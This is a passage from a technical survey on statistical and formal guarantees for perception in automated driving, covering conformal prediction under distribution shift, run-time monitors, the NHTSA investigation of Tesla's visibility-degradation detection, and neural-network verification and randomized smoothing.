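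In the simplest case, all calibration images are independent draws from one distribution $P$ and the new image comes from another, $Q$. The loss of coverage is at most $d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$. When the share of night images rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.4. The bound then guarantees coverage of at least 50%, while actual coverage in the example is 70%.

The engineers could do this calculation only because the example specifies the shift. For real images, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the densities, and proposes other ways to estimate the lost coverage from unlabelled data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of scoring below each possible value.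 The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is often much smaller, and it suits conformal prediction because coverage depends only on whether a score is below the threshold. But measuring it directly in operation would require the scores of true labels, which the car does not have.

Even a tiny distance matters when errors must be rare. If engineers allow 1 set in 10,000 to omit the true label, and the operating distribution differs from the calibration distribution by 0.001, the bound permits 11 omissions in 10,000. Barber and colleagues point out this weakness and give an alternative bound in which the shift multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it, but it requires stronger assumptions about the shift.

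The theorem is more useful as a guide to choosing weights. If conditions drift gradually, recent images should get more weight. With $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ and a distribution that changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this limit is 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most $\rho^k$ once $k$ labelled images from the new conditions have arrived. With the same $\rho$, about 300 such images bring the limit below 5 percentage points.

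Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a coverage target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values and the weighted version 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the standard method covered 89.9%, so its earlier shortfall came from the order of the data. They also note that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data.

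### Updating the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method watches for omissions and adjusts. At step $t$ it builds a prediction set with a working error level $\alpha_t$, learns the true answer, and sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the set omitted it and to 0 otherwise. The next level is

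$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the value they used in their experiments, each omission lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005. One omission therefore cancels nine successes, and the error rate settles towards 10%.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of data whatever:

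$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof first shows that the working level $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If it falls below 0, the next set contains every label, so it cannot omit the true one and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the next set is empty, which counts as an omission, and the level falls. Since the level stays within these bounds, and each omission lowers it and each success raises it by a known amount, the number of omissions must stay close to its target.

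With the same settings and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. The bound applies to an average over time, so omissions may still cluster. Starting from a working level of 0.1, the method could make 23 omissions in a row before it switched to sets containing every label.

The rule works badly for very rare errors. Suppose $\alpha = 0.0001$, the working level starts at $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ is still 0.005. After a single omission, the method outputs every label for about 9,800 images before the level is positive again. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.00001 avoids this, but the bound on the average then takes about a billion images to reach 1 in 10,000.

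Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 American presidential election. A fixed threshold lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis and when the predictions moved from counties in one time zone to those in the next. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Gibbs and Candès also proved results about coverage at a given time, but only for small shifts and a simplified model of how conditions change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls the assumptions behind those results unrealistic and derives bounds for shorter periods without them.

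The main obstacle for the braking system is obtaining the true answer. Stock prices arrive the next day and vote totals within hours, but a car never receives confirmation that the box was a pedestrian. Gibbs and Candès describe answers that arrive late or in large batches as an open problem. The car could sometimes check a distant box against a clearer view a few seconds later, but the same network would label both views and might be wrong both times. A fleet operator could send recordings to annotators and update the threshold every week, which would help with slow changes such as the seasons but not with a sudden fog bank.

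### Moving a lidar threshold to new conditions

If engineers have no reliable correction, they can test whether the old threshold still works. Patel and Jung (2026) did this for detectors that find cars in lidar data, in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They trained an ensemble of four networks on each of two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and counted a detection only when at least three of the four networks drew a matching box.

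Two measures of uncertainty determined which detections to accept. The spatial measure rises when the networks disagree about the position or size of the box, and the existence measure rises as their average confidence that a car is present falls. The aim was to limit the share of accepted detections in each frame that were wrong, averaged over frames.

Patel and Jung chose thresholds with Learn then Test and applied each one, unchanged, to other data. They did this in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets, each with its own detector. They used a confidence interval on separate test data to classify the limit as met, exceeded or undetermined. They repeated everything for five random splits of the frames. Before computing any outcome, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus 5% and 10% for exploration.

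The table gives the main results when every frame counts as an independent unit. "Exceeded" means the data showed a violation of the limit.

| Threshold moved | 1% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | Exceeded on 1 of 5 splits (KITTI, spatial measure) | Exceeded on at least 4 of 5 splits for at least one measure |
| Far to near | Exceeded on 3 of 5 splits (nuScenes, existence measure) | Met on all 5 splits |
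| Clear to rain | No violation shown | Exceeded on at least 4 of 5 splits for at least one measure |
| Rain to clear | No violation shown | Met on all 5 splits |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial measure | Exceeded on all 5 splits | Exceeded on all 5 splits |

When a threshold moved to a new condition still met the 1% limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. In one case it met the limit by accepting almost nothing, because a frame without accepted detections counts as free of errors. The move was not the only cause of the low acceptance, since even thresholds chosen in the new condition accepted a median of at most 33% of correct detections. For these detectors, the 1% limit itself excluded most correct detections, and a planner that receives fewer than a third of the correctly detected cars is hardly safer for meeting the limit.

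AUROC missed two of the three kinds of violation. The table shows how it changed in the moves to conditions with more wrong detections.

| Threshold moved | AUROC | Wrong detections before selection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI (spatial) | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes (spatial) | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes (existence) | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
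| nuScenes to KITTI (spatial) | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, AUROC did not fall, but with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. The threshold rejected nearly the same fractions of right and wrong detections as before, but there were more wrong detections before the threshold was applied, and they were spread differently over the frames. Apart from the difference in spread, these real data show the same effect as the invented example of the easy and hard roads.

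AUROC rose sharply from nuScenes to KITTI, but the limit did not hold. The networks agreed more closely on KITTI, so the spatial measure was lower there for both correct and wrong detections. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

All these results depend on treating frames as independent. In that analysis, 168 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive, meaning they showed that a threshold either met the limit or violated it. But neighbouring frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one unit, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive, and all five showed that a nuScenes threshold met the exploratory 10% limit.

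Under the zero-failure bound, choosing a threshold for a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent units without a false acceptance, and testing it takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, only 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45. Patel and Jung consider the recording the right unit unless someone shows that frames are independent. On that basis, two of the field's best-known datasets are too small to show whether any of these thresholds meets a 1% limit, in the old conditions or the new ones. The frame counts are still a useful warning, because the same violations appeared when each recording was kept entirely on one side of the split.

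Patel and Jung list further limitations of their study. Even recordings may not be independent, since several can come from the same car on the same day. The rain scenes differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change. The move between datasets changes the sensor, the place and the detector at once. They tested one network design, one way of estimating uncertainty and one class of object, and trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. Some "wrong" detections may be real cars that annotators overlooked. The limit ignores missed cars, so they call for a second target on the share of cars that reach the planner.

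Their practical advice is to choose either a separate threshold for each condition or one that passes in all of them. With separate thresholds, the car can get the distance from the box, but it needs a signal for rain, and that signal's errors count toward the allowed risk. A common threshold needs no such signal. If it meets the limit in both clear weather and rain, it also meets the limit for any mixture of the two, as long as the frames within each condition resemble the recorded ones. Snow would need at least 667 recordings of its own for the 1% limit.

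## Can a system notice at run time that its uncertainty estimates have failed?

A separate threshold for rain helps only if the car can detect rain, and engineers can't set a threshold for a condition missing from the calibration data. They therefore often propose a run-time monitor, a component that checks the perception system while the car is driving. If the camera images no longer resemble the calibration images, or if glare or dirt has degraded them, the monitor raises an alarm and the car switches to its fallback.

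In the braking example, the limit on wrong labels would then apply only while the monitor has not raised an alarm. The engineers would have to show that the monitor raises an alarm when operating conditions differ from the calibration data, but they would no longer have to assume that the two always match.

### What a monitor can check

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external monitors by where they get their data: the image, the network's inner layers, its output or another sensor.

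Ordinary image processing can detect water drops on a lens or bad lighting, but it tends to miss subtler changes such as an unfamiliar kind of object. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, can catch some of these. Because it learns from familiar images, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and a large difference between the image and its reconstruction triggers an alarm. However, an autoencoder and a pedestrian detector trained on the same data may learn different features, so the detector can still fail on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

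Other monitors compute an out-of-distribution score, a number meant to separate inputs like the training data from inputs unlike it. Some take it from the logits. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 and logits of 1, −1 and −2 both give "pedestrian" a score of 0.84. The energy score keeps that level by using

$$\ln \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is 4.17 for the first box and 1.17 for the second. If familiar boxes usually have values near 4, the second box is suspect. Scores of this kind need almost no extra computing. Ferreira and colleagues write that they show promise for detecting new classes, degraded images and attacks, but seem to do worse at detecting the network's actual errors.

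A monitor can also use the activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers produce for an image. One method records the average activations $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ in the training data and measures how far a new image's activations $f(x)$ are from the nearest average:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much activations normally vary around their class average. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and 16 where it is 0.5. Another method, which needs less computation, stores only which units were on or off for each training image and flags inputs that produce a new pattern. The results depend heavily on the layer used, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance for choosing it.

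Comparing sensors can reveal a pedestrian the detector drew no box for, which none of the confidence scores can do. If the network labels a patch as open road and the lidar measures an upright surface there, at least one of them is wrong. A second camera with a nearly identical view offers a similar check, because an object detected in only one image may have been missed in the other. Even with one camera, a box that appears and disappears across successive frames is suspicious. These checks work for position and shape, but lidar helps much less in telling whether an upright object is a person or a post. Comparing sensors also reveals nothing when both miss the same pedestrian.

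Finally, a monitor can check whether the car is still in its operational design domain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules. Its training data list each image's weather, scene, time of day and contrast, and whether the perception component made an error. An algorithm groups similar conditions around a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67, and learns which groups tend to produce errors. In the paper's benchmark, the monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors did while keeping the system available.

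Engineers can inspect such rules more easily than another opaque network, but the statistics behind the rules need care. Salvi and colleagues add a margin of $v\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}$ to a group's observed error rate $\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of images and $v$ depends on the confidence level. For a group of 20 images without an error, this margin is zero, whereas under the zero-failure bound the error rate could be as high as 14%. They also acknowledge that the monitor's classifier is often less than 100% accurate.

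### Testing a sequence of scores

One strange score is weak evidence of a change, because some familiar images also have strange scores, but a run of them is stronger evidence. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) describes a test, based on this idea, that can run indefinitely.

1. Give each new image a score that is higher for stranger images, and compute $p$, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with a random adjustment for ties. If the images are exchangeable, these values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
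2. Start with a capital of 1 and bet that $p$ will be low. For example, multiply the capital by 1.5 if $p$ is at most 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a chosen level $C$.

With exchangeable images the bet is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{capital ever reaches } C) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

With $C = 100$, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. An ordinary test at the 1% level, repeated every minute, would almost certainly raise one within a day.

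If fog pushes 80% of new scores into the stranger half, the capital typically grows by about 20% per image and rises from 1 to 100 in about 25 images. But in normal conditions the capital typically shrinks by 13% per image, so after 1,000 clear images it is almost zero and would need about 800 foggy images to reach 100.

The usual remedy is to start a new bet at every image and add up the capital from all the bets. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average wait for a false alarm is at least $C$ images. $C$ has to be a million to limit false alarms to an average of one per million images, or about one every 28 hours at ten frames a second. The fog alarm would then typically take 60 to 75 images, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 80 to 100 metres.

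Those figures assume exchangeable frames, which the successive frames of a drive are not. In the extreme case, every frame of a drive has about the same $p$. On half of all ordinary drives $p$ would then be below 0.5, and the simple version of the test would raise an alarm after 12 frames, or little more than a second. These would be false alarms, caused only by the similarity of neighbouring frames. Using one frame per drive avoids the problem, but the test then needs about 25 drives to detect the change, so it can catch only slow changes.

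The score also has to be computed without the true label, so the test reacts to any change in the images, including a harmless one such as a new road surface. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Harmless changes don't trigger this alarm, but it requires true labels, which the car does not get while driving.

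### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on detecting unfamiliar inputs. An alarm is useful when a network trained on Cityscapes encounters a dog, because the network has no class for dogs and cannot label it correctly. But many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and networks also make mistakes on familiar ones. Suppose 25 of the 40 wrong labels in the earlier table of 1,000 boxes come from familiar scenes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would catch only the other 15. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs.

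Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar, because they rely on a classifier that learned only to separate its own classes. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Detectors that treat high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar input can wrongly flag a familiar image that is ambiguous. Others look for unusual activations and can miss an unfamiliar object that produces ordinary ones. According to Li and colleagues, larger networks, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar images do not remove this problem.

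This criticism matters less if the monitor's only purpose is to reject doubtful boxes. A distant figure who might be walking or cycling is a good reason for caution, whether or not the training data contained similar figures. The criticism matters much more when engineers treat a monitor's lack of alarms as evidence that the calibration guarantee still applies, because that guarantee depends on where the data come from, which these detectors do not determine.

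### What familiar data cannot teach

Training a better detector on more familiar data cannot always solve the problem. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call the task learnable if, as the familiar training data grow, the detector's error approaches that of the best detector of its type for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike.

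To see why overlap is a problem, consider a simplified example in which 10% of familiar images are blurred and half of the images in operation are unfamiliar. If unfamiliar images are never blurred, a detector that rejects every blurred image wrongly rejects 5% of all images. If unfamiliar images are always blurred, a detector that accepts blurred images wrongly accepts 50% of all images. The familiar training data are identical in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from them which rule to use, however much data there is.

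Some detectors can still be useful despite these theorems. Fang and colleagues note that the conditions for impossibility may not hold in some practical settings, and they prove that the task is learnable in certain restricted ones. A monitor for water drops on a lens has a narrow task, and engineers can collect examples of wet lenses. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee that a detector trained on familiar images will recognise every unfamiliar thing that appears on the road.

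### The monitor's own error rates

Engineers can limit false alarms on familiar images with the same kind of conformal threshold they use for coverage. They can't use familiar data to limit misses in the same way, because the miss rate depends on the unfamiliar images.

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be far too high for a car. One common measure is the share of invalid inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of valid ones. At ten frames a second, rejecting the other 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average. If 1 frame in 1,000 is invalid and the monitor catches 90% of those, there are about 55 false alarms for each genuine one. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row, but this delays genuine alarms.

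The monitor's misses limit how far it can restore a guarantee. Suppose 1% of frames are foggy, and 0.1% of accepted boxes are wrong in clear weather but 20% in fog. Without a monitor, the selective risk is 0.30%. A monitor that rejects 90% of foggy frames and no clear ones reduces it to 0.12%, but the engineers can claim this only with evidence for the 90%. By the zero-failure bound, they need 29 independent stretches of fog without a miss to show a miss rate below 10%, and 2,995 to show one below 1 in 1,000. These tests would not measure how the monitor performs in smoke or facing a low sun.

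Published results are a poor substitute for such tests. Ferreira and colleagues describe conflicting findings in the literature and cite a comparison in which several monitors performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

Even a correct alarm may not help much if the car has no fallback that works without learned perception. In that case, the usual responses are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

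### Tesla's degradation detection

An American investigation concerns whether a monitor of this kind, already in use in Tesla's cars, detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead, and a human driver has to supervise it. Tesla introduced the monitor, a degradation detection system, by software update when it began to move away from radar in mid-2021.

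The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one death (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

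In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

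These findings support the limited conclusion that a monitor must detect the condition early enough for someone to respond. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, so if the alert comes one second before impact, the car will cover most or all of that distance before the driver brakes.

The nine crashes do not establish the monitor's miss rate. The agency selected them because something had gone wrong, so they exclude every trip on which the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over. The count of crashes may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that it could not identify such crashes consistently, given limits in its data and labelling. The public documents also do not describe how Tesla tested the monitor before releasing it.

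Tesla has publicly defended the camera-only design. During an earnings call in April 2025, it said that direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that radar had lowered the signal-to-noise ratio once the cameras became good enough. In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, he said that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar, but conceded that adding high-resolution radar would be better still. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Some of the company's answers to the regulator are not public, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records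 a confidentiality request covering one full response.

On 2 July 2026, the agency asked for much of the evidence needed to judge the monitor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks for:

- counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the monitor
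- the alarm thresholds, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained
- which conditions the system cannot recognise at all
- whether changes meant to reduce false braking caused the system to miss more real cases
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight answers, including those on test records and driver alerts, from 12 August to 23 September, but kept the August deadline for the detection times and error counts. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) covers events up to mid-October and lists no outcome of the investigation after the March upgrade.

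## What can be proved about the network itself, and against an attacker?

The guarantees for coverage, selective risk and monitors limit how often something goes wrong, and they rely on assumptions about how the operating data relate to the data engineers collected. Formal verification needs no such assumptions and no test data. A trained network is a fixed function made of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, so one can try to prove that its output has a certain property for every input in a region. The proof applies only to that network and that region.

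### How a proof works

For the braking system, the input region might contain every image that differs from one recorded frame by at most one brightness step per pixel. The output property might be that "pedestrian" keeps the highest logit. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an image in the region that violates it), or stops without an answer.

Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, say a change in brightness, and two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

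$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

Let $y$ be the lead of the "pedestrian" logit over its nearest rival, so the property is $y > 0$.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least −0.5. This bound is too low to be useful because it allows for both units equaling 1 at once, and no $x$ makes that happen.

Splitting the problem into cases solves it. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 1.5 - x \ge 0.5$. The case $x \le 0$ gives the same bound. But a network with $k$ units that can each be on or off needs up to $2^k$ cases.

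Linear bound propagation instead tracks how each unit depends on the input. Over this range, $h_1$ never exceeds $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. These limits sum to 1, so $y \ge 0.5$ without any splitting. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, $x = 1$ would give $y = -0.2$, a counterexample. In larger networks, linear bounds are usually too loose on their own, and the best tools combine them with splitting.

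### What current tools can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on common tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

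The table shows the winner's results on five sets of vision tasks.

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Same label when between one and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, 3.6 million parameters | Same label under small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Simplified YOLO detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
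| Two vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | Same label when each value changes by at most 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Same sign when each pixel changes by at most a set amount from 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The type of network, the size of the region and the choice of tasks also matter, since the transformer set excludes images that were easy to verify.

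Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained this way on CIFAR-10, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0% under changes of up to 2/255 per value. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's organizers rejected 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner because they were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. The tasks' designers had filtered out images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose faulty verifiers. The competition is therefore weak evidence that ACT's proofs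 are right. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its calculations, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, run the network on each and output the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no alteration smaller than

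$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change the output. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, researchers usually use the simpler $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

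The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with $p_A$. An alteration $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift does the most damage if the network separates the top label from the others by a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The probability of the top label then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

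The exact value of $p_A$ is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit. It picks the top label from a small sample of noisy copies, then counts how often that label appears in a larger sample. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9,900 of 10,000 copies in the larger sample are labelled "pedestrian". With 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.9865, so the certified radius is about 1.1. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the zero-failure bound would still allow about 7 exceptions in 10,000, so the radius could not exceed 1.6.

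The 99.9% refers to the random noise, not to the probability that the label is right. For any one image, the chance that the draws produce too large a radius is at most 1 in 1,000, so up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The noisy copies are independent, unlike the frames of a drive, because the engineers generate the noise themselves.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that have the right label and a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by passing each noisy image through a diffusion model, a generative model that can remove noise, before classifying it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give these figures for larger amounts of noise:

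| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method. It beats an earlier method that also adapts the noise at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does better than both at those radii. A classifier of the kind used here is right on 88.6% of images when no noise is added, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), so even modest certificates lower accuracy considerably.

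These radii are far smaller than the changes that fog or a sticker on a sign can cause. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, the same alteration changes each value by less than one step.

Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this computation with an approximation of how the network responds to noise. The binomial limit then applies to samples from the approximation, so the certificate depends on the approximation's accuracy.

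### A stable label can still be wrong

A verifier can prove that no small change to an image alters the network's label, even when that label is wrong. If the network labels a pedestrian as a static object, the proof can still be valid while the car drives at the pedestrian. Certified accuracy counts this case as an error only because a person has labelled the test image. Certified accuracy is therefore a test-set average, and extending it to the road requires the same statistical assumptions as before.

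Engineers would like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one, but nobody has a formal definition of "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. If such a definition existed, the car could use it instead of the network. This problem doesn't arise in the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance tasks, where five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify which advice is acceptable in each situation. The leading tools settled all 186 of those tasks, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

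One way around the problem is to verify the perception network together with a generative model that turns a description of a scene into an image. In one set of competition tasks, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A generator produces the camera image, and a second network estimates the distance from it. Because the true distance is an input, it is easy to state the property that the estimate must stay close to it. The competition's winner proved this property in 8 of 21 tasks and refuted it in 12.

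The proof covers only images that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. It applies to real driving only if real camera images are among them, or are close enough that the network treats them the same way. For example, if the generator never produces a pedestrian with an umbrella, the proof does not cover such pedestrians.

A geometric model can replace part of the learned generator. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses one to certify limits on the error in an estimated position and orientation. These limits still assume that the model describes what the camera records. In another set of competition tasks, the images come from dense 3D point maps of indoor scenes, and the goal is to determine whether a label stays the same when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small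 as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A perception contract avoids pixels altogether. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, a contract $M$ assigns to each state $x$ of the vehicle and its surroundings a set of acceptable perception outputs. The perception system $h$ conforms if

$$h(x, e) \in M(x)$$

for every relevant state $x$ and every environment $e$ in a stated range, such as a range of lighting conditions. For the braking system, the contract might require it to report every pedestrian within 40 metres and to place each one within 2 metres of the true position. Engineers can then try to prove that a controller with information this accurate always stops in time.

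That proof is conditional, because someone still has to show that the camera and network satisfy the contract. Researchers have constructed such contracts from data for lane keeping and aircraft landing, so they again have to ask whether the data represent operating conditions. The chair-avoiding robot described earlier was similar, since its planner was safe as long as a statistically calibrated margin held. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed error limit with a probabilistic model of the whole system, and includes a separate step to check that model in the environment where the system will operate. This seems more transparent, because it treats the model's fit to that environment as something to test.

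### When someone alters the input

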